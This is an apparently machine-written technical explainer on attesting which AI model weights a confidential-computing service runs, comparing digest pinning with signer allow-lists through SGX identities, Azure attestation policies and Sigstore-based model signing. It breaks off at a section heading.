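# Accepting model weights by signer identity or by exact digest in attestation policies

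## What does an attestation verifier check when a service says which model it runs?

Remote attestation lets a machine prove to a distant party what hardware and software it is running. It matters most when someone wants to send sensitive data to a computer that another organisation owns. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the vocabulary that later specifications follow. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published it in January 2023 as RFC 9334. One of its examples is a healthcare system that sends patients' electronic records to a machine only after confirming that the machine is in a good state.

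When the machine runs an AI service, the owner of the data may also want to know which model will process it. In practice, this means knowing which weights the service uses. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training produced and that the service loads from files when it starts. An operator can swap the weights without changing the rest of the service, so evidence about the program doesn't show which model is running. The owner needs evidence about the weights themselves and a rule for judging it. With digest pinning, the owner accepts only weights whose exact hash is on a list. With a signer allow-list, the owner accepts any weights signed by a listed publisher.

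### Protected hardware, measurements and evidence

This kind of attestation relies on a processor that can shield a program from the machine's operator, such as one with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. Both designs run a whole virtual machine in memory that the hardware encrypts with keys the cloud company's software never holds. AI services need the same protection on the graphics processor (GPU), where most of the computation happens. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which the GPU boots into a confidential mode, the hardware encrypts the link between the processor and the GPU, and the remote party receives a signed report from each.

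A measurement is a hash of what the machine loaded. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that on AMD's chips, a small security processor hashes the virtual machine's starting memory page by page and includes each result in the next hash. The final value changes if one byte changes or if the same pages arrive in a different order. The security processor then signs a report containing this value, using a key it derives from secrets fused into the chip at the factory. AMD's certificates link that key to AMD. The evidence is the signed report plus any further claims the machine attaches.

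The launch measurement covers the firmware, the operating system kernel and the other contents of the boot image. It does not cover files that the virtual machine reads from disk afterwards, which usually include the model weights, so software inside the virtual machine has to account for them. AMD's report has a 64-byte field that this software can fill. The software can write a document of extra claims and put the document's hash in the field, and the hardware signs the hash along with the rest of the report.

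Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, extended attestation to the weights in a system that answers questions about private documents, clinical notes among them. They ran it on an Intel TDX machine with an Nvidia H100 GPU. Their code hashes the weights once at startup, inside the protected environment, and produces

σ = Sign(*sk*, Hash(weights), nonce)

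where *sk* is a secret key that the hardware guards and the nonce is a random number that the verifier picks for this one request.

So the claim about the weights comes from software, and the hardware supports it only indirectly, by measuring that software. A faulty loader could hash one file and run another, and the evidence would then contain the wrong hash under a valid signature. From here on, we assume that the digest in the evidence, written *d*, is the digest of the weights the service loaded.

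The verifier also trusts the hardware, which can be compromised. Asad and colleagues describe how researchers chained several firmware flaws to extract the root attestation secret from first-generation SEV-SNP chips, which is enough to forge reports from those chips.

### What a digest proves and what a signature proves

A digest is the short output of a cryptographic hash function. SHA-256, a common choice, turns an input of any size into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same output. If a file's digest matches the one you expected, you have the file you expected, but you don't learn who made it or whether it is any good. Asad and colleagues make the same point about launch measurements, which they call "identity, not behavior". A report on a backdoored image gives the correct measurement of that image.

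A model normally comes as several files. A simple way to reduce them to one value is to hash each file, list the file names and digests in a fixed order, and hash that list. The result, *d*, identifies the exact bytes, so the same weights saved in another file format have a different digest.

To create a digital signature, the signer uses a secret key *sk* to compute σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*) over a message *m*. Anyone who has the matching public key *pk* can check that Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ) = 1. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the secret key signed exactly this message, but the verifier needs some other reason to connect the key with a name. The signature also does not expire by itself if the signer later wants to withdraw it. For a model, the message can be very short, because a signature over the digest *d* commits the signer to every byte of the weights.

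The two signatures involved are easy to confuse. The hardware signs evidence that the machine loaded weights with digest *d*. The publisher signs the weights themselves, perhaps months earlier and without knowing which machine will load them.

*Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Measured Component* (Frost, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), an IETF standard since July 2026, defines a format for describing one measured object inside a piece of evidence. Each entry holds a name and a digest (or the raw value), and optionally a version and a list of "authorities", the parties that signed the object. Frost and colleagues warn that an authority's signature is unrelated to the attester's signature on the evidence. Their worked examples are mostly boot loaders, but the definition includes data in a file system, so it covers a model's weights.

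A claim designed for models is further off. Messous (2026), in *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, notes that the IETF's general token for evidence defines no claims specific to AI, and proposes one for the hash of a model's weights and architecture. The proposal was an individual draft, and its February version expired in August 2026.

### Who does what

A hypothetical hospital keeps its patient records encrypted and wants an AI service running in a cloud company's data centre to summarise them. The hospital will release the decryption key only to an attested service running an approved model from one particular publisher. The publisher has issued three versions, M1, M2 and M3, with digests *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃, and will later withdraw M2.

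Birkholz and colleagues divide the work of attestation into seven roles.

| Role | Task | In the hospital example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The AI service and the protected hardware under it |
| Verifier | Judges the evidence and issues an attestation result | A checking service that the hospital runs |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The hospital's key service |
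| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's abilities, such as secure signing | The makers of the processor and the GPU |
| Reference value provider | Supplies expected measurements | The developer of the service software; the publisher, for *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ |
| Verifier owner | Writes the appraisal policy for evidence | The hospital's security staff |
| Relying party owner | Writes the policy for acting on results | The staff responsible for patient records |

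One organisation can hold several roles, as the hospital does here. In Google Cloud's attestation service, however, Google is the verifier and maintains the verifier's policies, while a customer's key management system can be the relying party. A customer with its own rule about models would then have to write it into the relying party's policy, because Google controls the verifier's policies.

A reference value provider may suggest how to compare its values with the evidence, but *RATS Endorsements* (Thaler, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026), a draft update to RFC 9334, treats such suggestions as hints and makes the verifier owner authoritative for the appraisal policy. The publisher can announce that *d*₃ is the digest of its newest model, perhaps in a signed manifest that uses a format such as the IETF's draft CoRIM, but the hospital decides whether its verifier accepts *d*₃.

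### One request, from evidence to key

Suppose the service has loaded M3.

1. The service boots. The processor measures the boot image. The loader, which is part of that image, hashes the weights and gets *d* = *d*₃.
2. The service creates a fresh key pair in protected memory and asks the hospital's key service for the records key. The verifier picks a nonce, and the key service passes it on.
3. The service writes a document with its claims: the model's name and version, *d*, and its new public key. It hashes the document together with the nonce and puts the hash into the report's free field. The processor signs the report, and the GPU contributes a report of its own.
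4. The service sends all of this to the key service, which forwards it to the verifier without interpreting it.
5. The verifier checks that the hardware signatures lead back to the chip makers' certificates, that the nonce is the one it issued, that the measurement of the boot image equals a reference value, and that the claims document matches the hash in the report. Then it applies the hospital's rule about models to *d*.
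6. If everything passes, the verifier signs an attestation result. The key service checks that signature, applies its own policy, and encrypts the records key to the public key from step 3. Only the attested machine can decrypt it.

Without the fresh public key, an impostor could relay a genuine machine's evidence and collect the records key itself. Asad and colleagues describe the same technique for tying an encrypted connection to an attested machine.

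This order of events is common. In *EnclaveX* (2026), a system for confidential AI on processors and GPUs, the virtual machine typically gets its key from a key service after passing attestation. Birkholz and colleagues call the hospital's arrangement the background-check model, by analogy with an employer who asks a former employer about an applicant. In their passport model, the service instead sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result, and presents that result to one or more relying parties, possibly from a cache. The verifier checks the evidence in the same way in both models.

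The key service refuses by default, so it does not release the key if the evidence fails the verifier's policy, if the result fails the key service's own policy, or if the verifier is unreachable.

The nonce proves that the hardware signed the report after the verifier chose the nonce, so nobody can replay older evidence. It does not prove that the loader computed *d* at that moment. In Duddu and He's design, the hash is computed at startup, which may be long before the request. Birkholz and colleagues leave the signer to ensure that such older values still hold when it signs them, and the assumption about *d* also covers this case.

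According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a pass gives the relying party evidence that the machine started with approved software in genuine protected hardware. The strength of that evidence depends on the hardware, how current the reference values are, and how much one trusts the vendor's attestation infrastructure.

### The two rules

The disagreement between pinning and signing concerns only the end of step 5. Write *B* for all the checks that come before it: hardware signatures, nonce, boot image, claims document. Both rules require *B* to pass. Let *D* be a list of digests and *S* a list of signer identities. Then:

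- **Digest pinning:** accept if *B* passes and *d* ∈ *D*.
- **Signer allow-list:** accept if *B* passes and there is a valid signature σ over *d* by some identity *s* ∈ *S*.

If the hospital pins all three versions, then *D* = {*d*₁, *d*₂, *d*₃}, and the service running M3 gets its key because *d*₃ is in *D*. This fits the IETF architecture without additions. Birkholz and colleagues give membership in a set of reference values as an example of what a policy can check. Thaler and colleagues similarly describe the general case as comparing an attester's actual state, which has one value for each claim, with a reference state that has a set of values for each claim.

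With a signer allow-list, *S* contains only the publisher, and the verifier does not compare *d* with anything. Instead, it must receive the signature σ and check that it is the publisher's. In the simplest case, *s* is a public key and the test is Verify(*s*, *d*, σ) = 1. If the signer identity is instead the name in a certificate, or an account name together with the service that vouched for it, the verifier must first establish that the signing key belonged to that name.

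*S* also needs a scope. Thaler and colleagues point out that a set of trusted endorsers alone is not enough, since a verifier might trust an operating system's vendor to describe the operating system but not the hardware. By the same reasoning, if the publisher is in *S*, the verifier should trust it only for model weights and not for anything else the service loads.

Commercial policy languages already support both rules, though for packaged programs (container images) and not for weights. Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* lists one condition that compares an image's digest with an exact SHA-256 value, and another that looks for a signature by a key with a given fingerprint, which is the SHA-256 digest of the public key. A policy author therefore enters a similar hexadecimal string for either condition, and Google's documentation describes the purpose of both in the same words, as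 letting several parties agree on an authorised workload. However, the first condition accepts only one image, while the second accepts any image the key's holder signs.

Without further conditions, the second rule accepts any valid signature from a listed identity, regardless of how old the signature is or which model it covers. Later sections add conditions one at a time.

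## What changes when a policy accepts a signer instead of a list of digests?

As long as the publisher has issued only M1, M2 and M3, the hospital accepts the same models whether it pins *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ or lists the publisher in *S*. The two rules differ once the publisher signs a fourth model, M4. Under pinning, the verifier refuses M4 until someone at the hospital adds *d*₄. Under the signer rule, the verifier accepts M4 immediately, perhaps before anyone at the hospital knows that it exists.

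The rules differ in who can add to the set of accepted models. With pinning, only the policy's owner can. The owner is usually the relying party, according to Microsoft's *How to author an attestation policy*, and here it is the hospital. With a signer allow-list, the publisher adds to the set each time it signs something, and so can anyone who obtains its signing power. An attacker can do this without stealing the key. *Malware in the SGX supply chain* (Crăciun, Felber and colleagues, 2019) showed that malware on a build machine can alter a program just before signing, so that the developer's own process puts a valid signature on the altered version.

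The set also never shrinks by itself under a plain signer rule, because old signatures stay valid. The hospital can drop M2 from a pinned list by deleting *d*₂, but removing the publisher from *S* drops M1 and M3 as well.

The number of accepted models matters because the cloud company chooses which one to load. A dishonest company would load whichever suited it best, so a single bad model in the set is enough to cause harm.

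### What a list costs

Suppose the publisher releases 12 versions a year, each in three file formats, and the hospital's departments keep 40 separate policies, each with its own list of digests. Each format of each version has its own digest, so the hospital must add 12 × 3 = 36 digests to every policy each year, or 36 × 40 = 1,440 entries in total. At five minutes an entry, this takes 120 hours. If the policies accept the signer instead, the hospital adds 40 entries at the start and none for new releases.

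All 40 policies must also contain the right digest before the cloud company switches to M4, or some departments will lose their summaries.

The signer rule also requires policy edits, though fewer, when the publisher replaces its key. Microsoft's *Claim sets*, part of the documentation for its verifier service, Azure Attestation, describes the procedure. The policy first accepts the old key, then both keys, and finally only the new one. If the policy's owner adds the new key too late, attestation fails. Each key change takes two edits per policy, or 80 edits across 40 policies.

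The figure of 1,440 assumes that every policy has its own list. If all 40 policies use one shared list, 36 entries are enough, and if the hospital also accepts only one file format, 12 are enough. A script could add the entries, but people would still have to judge whether a new model is good enough for patient records. Testing each release for two working days would take the hospital 24 days a year, however many policies it has.

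The signer rule saves those 24 days only if the hospital lets unreviewed models process its records. M4 could be a genuine release from an honest publisher and still omit drug doses from summaries more often than M3 did. The hospital could keep testing under a signer rule, but the key service would release keys without requiring the results.

### Two identities in Intel SGX

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), available in its processors since 2015, supported both rules long before anyone attested AI models. SGX protects an enclave, a part of a program that runs in its own encrypted memory, rather than a whole virtual machine. *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013) describes two values that identify each enclave.

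MRENCLAVE identifies the exact code. It is a SHA-256 digest of a log that records the contents of each memory page, the page's position and its security flags. MRSIGNER identifies whoever signed the enclave, and is a hash of the signer's public key. The enclave's author ships it with a small signed certificate that contains the expected MRENCLAVE, the author's public key, a product ID and a security version number. When a machine loads the enclave, the processor does the following:

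1. It computes MRENCLAVE from what it actually loads.
2. It checks the certificate's signature, using the public key inside the certificate.
3. It compares the computed MRENCLAVE with the signed one, and refuses to start the enclave if they differ.
4. It hashes the public key and stores the result as MRSIGNER, along with the product ID and security version number.

The processor doesn't check whose key signed an enclave. Intel (2018) warns in its SGX developer guide that anyone can modify an enclave and sign it again with their own key. The modified enclave starts normally, but its MRSIGNER is different. A verifier therefore can't rely on a valid signature alone and has to compare MRSIGNER with a value it already trusts.

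The author assigns the product ID and the security version number. The product ID distinguishes the author's products. The author raises the security version number when a release improves security, but not when it only fixes ordinary bugs. As Anati and colleagues point out, several product versions with different features can therefore share a security version number.

Intel gives both rules as examples of reasonable policies. A relying party can trust one exact version of an enclave, identified by its measurement, or it can use a looser policy that checks the product ID as well as the signer.

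The precedent applies only partly, because these values describe a program and the hospital wants to identify weights. In SGX, the processor itself checks the program's signature and reports the signer, and AMD's SEV-SNP can do the same for virtual machines. Neither does this for a weights file that software reads later.

### Keys that later versions can use

The signer's identity has a second use in SGX. An enclave loses the contents of its memory when it stops, so it has to encrypt anything it wants to keep and store it on disk. Intel's term for this is sealing. The processor derives the encryption key from a secret in the chip, and the enclave chooses which identity goes into the derivation. Leaving out some inputs, the options are

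*K* = KDF(chip secret, MRENCLAVE)

*K* = KDF(chip secret, MRSIGNER, product ID, *v*)

where KDF is a key derivation function, which always returns the same key for the same inputs, and *v* is a security version number no higher than the enclave's own.

With MRENCLAVE in the derivation, only identical code on the same machine gets the same key, so an updated enclave can't read its predecessor's data. Using MRSIGNER instead lets the updated enclave read that data. Suppose an enclave with security version number 1 has a flaw, and its author issues a repaired version with number 2. The new version requests the key with *v* = 1, reads the old data, and encrypts it again under the key with *v* = 2. The flawed version can't get that key, so it can't read anything sealed after the repair, but it can still read any copy of the old data that someone kept.

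Anati and colleagues recommend the MRENCLAVE option where old data should become useless after someone finds a vulnerability, as with a login credential that the service provider can replace. But the simplest sealing function in Intel's development kit uses the signer's identity by default (Intel, 2016). Intel's introduction to sealing also mentions sharing sealed data between different applications from one firm. The product ID originally restricted this sharing because it was a compulsory input to the key. The security company Fortanix reports in *Upcoming Intel® SGX Features Explained* that the product ID is no longer compulsory.

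Sealing can let an updated enclave bypass a pinned policy. Suppose the hospital pins one enclave's MRENCLAVE and releases the records key to that enclave, which seals the key to its signer's identity. After an update, the new version reads the key from disk without sending evidence to anyone, so the hospital's list controls only the first release of the key. To prevent this, the hospital has to check how an enclave stores secrets before pinning it.

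*Portrait of a TEE*, a post on the forum of the blockchain organisation Flashbots, discusses the same trade-off for keys that belong to an application rather than to one version of it. Such keys are attractive because an application can run on many machines and from images that change over time, and so outlast any one measurement. However, a flaw in any version could leak them.

### Why the signer's key alone accepts too much

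Azure Attestation turns the SGX values into claims that a policy can test.

| Claim | What it contains | Who determines it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x-ms-sgx-mrenclave | Digest of the exact code and initial data | The processor, from what it loads |
| x-ms-sgx-mrsigner | Hash of the signer's public key | The processor, from the certificate |
| x-ms-sgx-product-id | Which of the author's products this is | The author |
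| x-ms-sgx-svn | Security version number | The author |
| x-ms-sgx-is-debuggable | Whether debugging is on, which exposes the enclave's memory | Whoever loads the enclave |

Microsoft recommends checking MRSIGNER instead of MRENCLAVE because even trivial code changes alter MRENCLAVE. The policies in Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* are close to the hospital's situation because they decide when a key vault releases a key. The first SGX example requires one value of MRSIGNER and tests no other claim about the enclave.

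If the hospital copied that example, it would accept far more than it intended. The publisher might also sell an enclave that logs every document it reads, for customers who need that. The same key would sign both products, so both would have the same MRSIGNER. The cloud company could load the logging product, or an old version with a known flaw, and receive the records key. It could also load the right product with debugging on and read the records from memory, unless the attestation service's policy excludes debuggable enclaves.

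A better policy names the product, sets a minimum security version number and rules out debugging. In Azure Attestation's language, with invented values, it looks like this:

```
version=1.0;
authorizationrules
{
  [type=="x-ms-sgx-mrsigner", value=="PUBLISHER_KEY_HASH"] &&
  [type=="x-ms-sgx-product-id", value==7] &&
  [type=="x-ms-sgx-svn", value>=3] &&
  [type=="x-ms-sgx-is-debuggable", value==false]
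  => permit();
};
```

Microsoft's *Claim and claim rules* explains that `&&` requires every condition to hold and that a policy can compare integers with `>=`. This policy still accepts future versions of product 7 without being edited.

Such policies are easy to get wrong. The heading of Microsoft's second key-release example describes a check of MRSIGNER *or* MRENCLAVE, but the code requires both. Someone who copied it expecting either value to be enough would pin one exact enclave, and the policy would reject the next release. The sample SGX policy in Intel's *Author a custom policy* (2023) deliberately tests all five values together, which makes it a pinning policy with extra checks. The debugging check matters even there, because MRENCLAVE is the same whether debugging is on or off.

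A signer rule for model weights needs the same kind of product check. The publisher might sign a clinical summariser, a general chat model and an unfinished experiment, and the hospital has approved only the summariser. In the simplest scheme the publisher signs just the digest *d*, which leaves the verifier with no trustworthy statement of which product *d* belongs to. Anyone could attach the label "summariser" to the experiment. The publisher has to sign the label together with the digest,

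σ = Sign(*sk*, (*d*, product, security version))

as an SGX author does in the enclave's certificate. Alternatively, the publisher can use a different key for each product. Intel recommends at least separate keys for test and release builds, since otherwise a policy that trusts the release key also accepts every test build.

### Five attacks on the hospital

The table compares both rules in their plain form, with no product or version conditions.

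| Attack | Digest pinning | Signer allow-list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swapped file: the operator replaces M3 with altered weights | Refuses: the digest is not in *D* | Refuses: no signature by the publisher matches |
| Old but signed version: the operator loads M2 after the publisher withdraws it | Refuses once the hospital deletes *d*₂ | Accepts |
| Stolen signing power: an attacker signs weights of their own | Refuses unless the hospital adds the digest | Accepts until the hospital stops trusting the key |
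| Dishonest publisher: it signs a model with a hidden backdoor | Refuses until the hospital adds the digest | Accepts immediately |
| Another product: the operator loads a different model that the publisher signed | Refuses | Accepts |

The two rules protect equally well against a swapped file, the attack people usually have in mind when they ask for attested weights. Pinning digests protects better against the other four attacks.

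A policy that accepts a signer can add conditions to limit which signed weights the operator can load. A product check stops the operator from loading another product, and a minimum security version can stop an old one, if the publisher raises the number when it withdraws a model. But the signer sets both the product label and the version number. An attacker who can sign as the publisher can label malicious weights as the summariser and give them the highest version number allowed. These conditions therefore protect the hospital only from the operator, not from a bad signer. To stop accepting weights signed with a stolen key, the hospital has to learn of the theft and have a way to stop trusting the key.

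How well pinning digests protects against a bad signer depends on what the hospital does before it adds a digest. If its staff copy each new digest from the publisher's website, the hospital will still accept a dishonest publisher's backdoored model, just a few days later than it would under a signer rule. The attack that Crăciun and colleagues describe would also get through, because the malware acts before the measurement, and a publisher that didn't notice it would announce the altered version's digest as the correct one. Even a careful test can miss a backdoor. The delay helps somewhat, since someone else may discover the problem in the meantime, but most of the protection has to come from the hospital's review.

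### The case for each rule

The strongest argument for pinning is that only the hospital can change what it accepts. A later theft at the publisher, a change in its ownership or a careless release does not affect a list that contains only *d*₃. The hospital also knows exactly which models could have read its records, which helps if it ever has to investigate.

The counterargument is that a stale list can be dangerous too. If M3 repairs a serious flaw in M2, a hospital that is slow to add *d*₃ must keep using M2 or stop the service. A team with 1,440 entries to add may also start copying them in without review. It then does all the work of pinning but gets little more protection than a signer rule gives.

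The main argument for a signer rule is that the hospital depends on the publisher anyway. Nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its billions of weights. If the hospital trusts M3 mostly because of the publisher's reputation, refusing M4 until somebody enters its digest adds delay and little safety. Microsoft likewise prefers MRSIGNER because a verifier that requires exact code rejects harmless updates.

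That reason is weaker for weights than for code. A developer can recompile a program every day after trivial edits, each time getting a new digest for nearly the same program. A publisher who changes weights usually means to change how the model behaves. The closest equivalent to a trivial edit is saving the same weights in another format, which accounts for two thirds of the entries in the 1,440 example but none of the 12 releases. The hospital can also test a model even though it can't read the weights. It may trust M3 because M3 has produced good summaries for weeks, which M4 has not yet done.

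As a compromise, the hospital could sign the models itself. Google demonstrates this approach in a tutorial for Confidential Space, its service for running attested programs on other parties' data. In the tutorial, one bank writes a program that queries a second bank's customer data. The second bank audits the program, signs the image, and names its own public key in its access policy. It can then audit and sign each new image without changing the policy. For the hospital, this would replace 1,440 policy entries with 36 signatures a year, and the hospital would still review every model before accepting it.

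Google argues that moving from digests to signatures does not reduce security, because the trust boundaries stay the same. This is mostly right when the owner of the data holds the signing key, as in the tutorial. It would be wrong if the bank that wrote the program also signed it. A hospital that lists its model's publisher as an accepted signer is in the same position, because the publisher both makes and signs the model.

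If the hospital uses its own key, it still has to protect that key, and it can't take back a signature as easily as it can delete a digest. In the tutorial, the bank that runs the program also tells the service where to look for signatures. An operator in that position could keep a copy of the hospital's signature on M2 and present it after the hospital deleted the original.

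## How are model weights signed, and how does a keyless signature name its signer?

To put the publisher on its allow-list *S*, the hospital needs signatures in a format its verifier can read and an exact way to name the publisher. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) provides both. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, developed it with engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the signing tool in April 2025. In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the signature format as a standard that other tools could implement. Much of the technology comes from Sigstore, an OpenSSF project for signing ordinary software.

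### What the signature file contains

An OMS signature is a separate file, by default `model.sig`, which the publisher distributes alongside the weights. For M3 it might have this structure (the file names and digests are invented):

```
Sigstore bundle
├─ material for checking the signature
└─ DSSE envelope
   ├─ signature
   └─ in-toto statement
      ├─ config.json              5c1a...
      ├─ tokenizer.json           e880...
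      ├─ weights-1.safetensors    9e07...
      └─ weights-2.safetensors    b34f...
```

The signing tool hashes each of the model's files, with SHA-256 or another supported function, and lists every path with its digest. It puts the list into an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about software. It then signs the statement and puts the statement and signature together in a Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE). Finally, it wraps the envelope in a Sigstore bundle, which adds what a verifier needs to check the signature. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), this is a public key or a chain of certificates for conventional signers, and a certificate and the details of a transparency log entry for keyless signers.

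Someone who has downloaded the model checks the signature on the statement, hashes the files again and compares each result with the list. Red Hat signed one of IBM's Granite models and then deleted its configuration file, and verification failed.

A single signature over the whole list of files prevents an operator from combining M2's weights with M3's tokenizer undetected. If the publisher signed each file separately, every file in that combination would still have a valid signature.

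Hashing every file also takes time. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report that the 1.6-billion-parameter model GPT2-XL takes up to 26 seconds to hash sequentially on an ordinary processor. Assuming four bytes per parameter, GPT2-XL is about 6.4 GB, so the 131 GB copy of Llama 3.1 shown in NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* would take about nine minutes at the same speed. OMS can shorten this by hashing several files, or parts of one large file, in parallel. Gan and Ghodsi moved the hashing to the GPU and authenticated models up to 269 times faster than on the processor.

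### From a signed list to one digest

The hospital's verifier receives only the digest *d*, so it needs a single value for the whole signed list. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), suggests computing that value as a root hash over the file hashes.

The project's descriptions differ on where this value goes. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) describes the subject of the statement as the list of paths and digests. In the issue-tracker discussion *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, the developer ralphbean describes it as the model's root hash. The hospital's verifier can handle either, because it can compute the root hash from a signed list.

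However, to compute *d*, the loader has to hash the same files in the same order as the publisher did. If it hashes only the weights and the publisher also signed the tokenizer, the values differ and the verifier rejects a genuine M3. The `digest` command in securesign's *Model Transparency*, a newer version of the tool, prints a model's digest under the same rules as the signing command, so a loader could use it instead of its own code.

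OMS has a place for extra fields, which could hold the product label and security version number that a signer rule needs. But Maruseac and colleagues listed support for these fields as still to come, and in October 2025 Sigstore still described signed model information as a plan. Until these fields are supported, the publisher needs a separate signer identity for each product.

Version 1.0 of the tool is unsuitable for automating these checks because its command reported success even when verification had failed. A script that relied on the command's exit code would have accepted altered weights. Sigstore's *Releases* lists the fix under version 1.0.1.

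### Three kinds of signer

| Signer | What the publisher keeps | What the hospital enters in its policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare key | A secret key, possibly inside a hardware device | The public key |
| Certificate | A secret key and a certificate for it | The root certificate that the publisher's certificate leads back to |
| Keyless | Control of an account | The account name and the service that confirms it |

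A bare key involves no third party, but the hospital must edit its policy whenever the publisher changes the key. With certificates, the publisher can replace its signing key without telling anyone, as long as the new certificate leads back to the same root. But OMS's command for checking certificates takes a certificate file but not a signer's name, so the hospital would accept anything signed under that root.

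CoSAI objects to both arrangements because long-lived keys can leak, and whoever obtains one can sign malicious models. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends keyless signing as the default for every machine-learning pipeline. The publisher then has no long-lived key to leak, but an attacker can still take over the publisher's account.

### Keyless signing, step by step

Suppose an engineer at the publisher signs M3 by hand. Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview* describes how the certificate comes about (steps 2 to 5).

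1. **Login.** The signing tool opens a browser page, where the engineer logs in to an account at Google, Microsoft or GitHub. The login uses OpenID Connect (OIDC), a protocol by which one service confirms to another who an account belongs to.
2. **Identity token.** The tool receives a short signed document that names the account, the service that issued the token and the time at which it expires.
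3. **Short-lived key.** The tool generates a new key pair for this one signature.
4. **Request.** It sends the token and the new public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. It also signs the account identifier in the token with the new secret key, which proves that it holds that key.
5. **Certificate.** Fulcio fetches the login service's public keys, checks the token, and checks the proof from step 4. Then it issues a certificate that links the new public key to the account, and adds the certificate to a public log.
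6. **Signature.** The tool signs the statement about M3 with the secret key and records the signature in a transparency log.
7. **Discarded key.** The tool throws the secret key away.

Sigstore's *Fulcio* gives the certificate's lifetime as 10 minutes. The hospital may check the signature a year later, so its verifier has to use the time in the log entry to determine whether the certificate was valid when the publisher signed.

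Write *c* for the certificate, *pk* for the public key in it, *t*₀ for the start of its validity and *t* for the time of signing. The verifier accepts a signature σ over the statement *m* if

- *c* leads back to Fulcio's root certificate,
- *t*₀ ≤ *t* ≤ *t*₀ + 10 minutes,
- Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ) = 1, and
- the account and the issuer in *c* equal the values in the policy.

Only the last condition concerns the publisher. Anyone with a Google account can produce a signature that meets the other three, just as anyone can sign an SGX enclave with their own key. The tool therefore has no default signer, and in *model_signing*, the documentation of its programming library, Sigstore tells users to configure verification themselves.

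Keyless signing also adds parties that the hospital must trust. Fulcio could issue a certificate for the publisher's account without the publisher's knowledge, and anyone who controls the login service could obtain one by creating a false token. An organisation that does not want to depend on the public Fulcio can run a private copy of Sigstore.

### Where the certificate names the signer

The certificate records the account in its subject alternative name, a standard field for the holder's name. Fulcio's *certificate specification* allows exactly one entry there, either an e-mail address or a URI (an identifier in the form of a web address). A custom field records the issuer, the service that confirmed the account.

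A policy author might guess some of these values wrong. Sigstore's *OIDC Usage in Fulcio* says that a person who logs in with GitHub appears under their e-mail address, not their GitHub username. The login passes through Dex, an intermediate service that Sigstore runs, but in Red Hat's example of a GitHub login, the issuer to match is GitHub's address, `https://github.com/login/oauth`, not Dex's. It is safest to get both the identity and the issuer from the publisher and compare them with the certificate on a release that the hospital already trusts.

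IBM publishes the two values for its Granite models as part of a command. Without the options that skip Git's own files, it reads:

```
python -m model_signing verify sigstore \
  --signature model.sig \
  --identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com \
  --identity_provider https://sigstore.verify.ibm.com/oauth2 \
  .
```

The `--identity` option gives the account, and `--identity_provider` gives the issuer, here a login service at IBM's own address. The final dot is the current folder, which holds the model's files. The command doesn't specify a private copy of Sigstore, so it uses the public one.

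In the text above the command, IBM writes the address in lower case, as `granite.preview@ibm.com`, unlike in the command itself. Mail systems generally ignore case, but a verifier that compares text exactly treats the two spellings as different accounts. A hospital that copied the address from the text would refuse every genuine Granite model, which would be a nuisance but safer than accepting models it shouldn't.

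### Why the account needs its issuer

A policy for Granite that checked only the e-mail address would not check which login service supplied it. Fulcio accepts addresses from several services, and a token from any of them could contain `Granite.Preview@ibm.com`. Fulcio requires the service to mark the address as verified but cannot check this itself. For accounts named by a URI or a username, Sigstore's rules also require the issuer's domain to correspond to the account's domain, but they list no such requirement for e-mail addresses.

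An attacker could therefore pick whichever login service is easiest to exploit, such as one that verifies email addresses carelessly or one where a former employee still has an account under their old work address. If the policy also names IBM's login service, a certificate obtained through any other service fails verification.

Checking the issuer alone would be far worse, since `https://accounts.google.com` covers everyone who has a Google account.

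### People and automated workflows

An e-mail address identifies whoever can log in to one account. The engineer who signs M3 might sign an experiment the next day under the same address, and the hospital's verifier could not distinguish the two by signer. When the engineer leaves the company, the hospital has to change its policy.

The publisher can instead let an automated workflow sign. On GitHub, a workflow is a script that the company stores with its code, and GitHub can give each run of the script an identity token. Nobody logs in. The certificate then contains an account name of this form:

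```
https://github.com/OWNER/REPOSITORY/.github/workflows/FILE@refs/heads/BRANCH
```

For GitHub Actions, the issuer is `https://token.actions.githubusercontent.com`. The account name includes the repository (the project's code store), the workflow file and the branch (a line of development within the repository). GitLab and Buildkite, which are similar services, use comparable names. Google Cloud uses the name of a service account, which is an account for programs instead of people.

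This gives the hospital much more information than an e-mail address does. It identifies one release process, and the publisher can require a second employee to approve any change to that branch. But an attacker who hijacks the workflow can sign under its name.

A workflow's name can also mislead a verifier about which repository started the run. GitHub allows a workflow in one repository to call a workflow file in another, and the certificate names the called file. In Sigstore's sample token, the file is in the repository `octo-automation`, while the run belongs to `octo-repo`. If a publisher let outsiders call its signing file, a stranger might be able to run it on their own weights and get a certificate that names the publisher's workflow. Fulcio records the repository that started the run in a separate field, so the verifier can check that too.

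### What loose patterns let in

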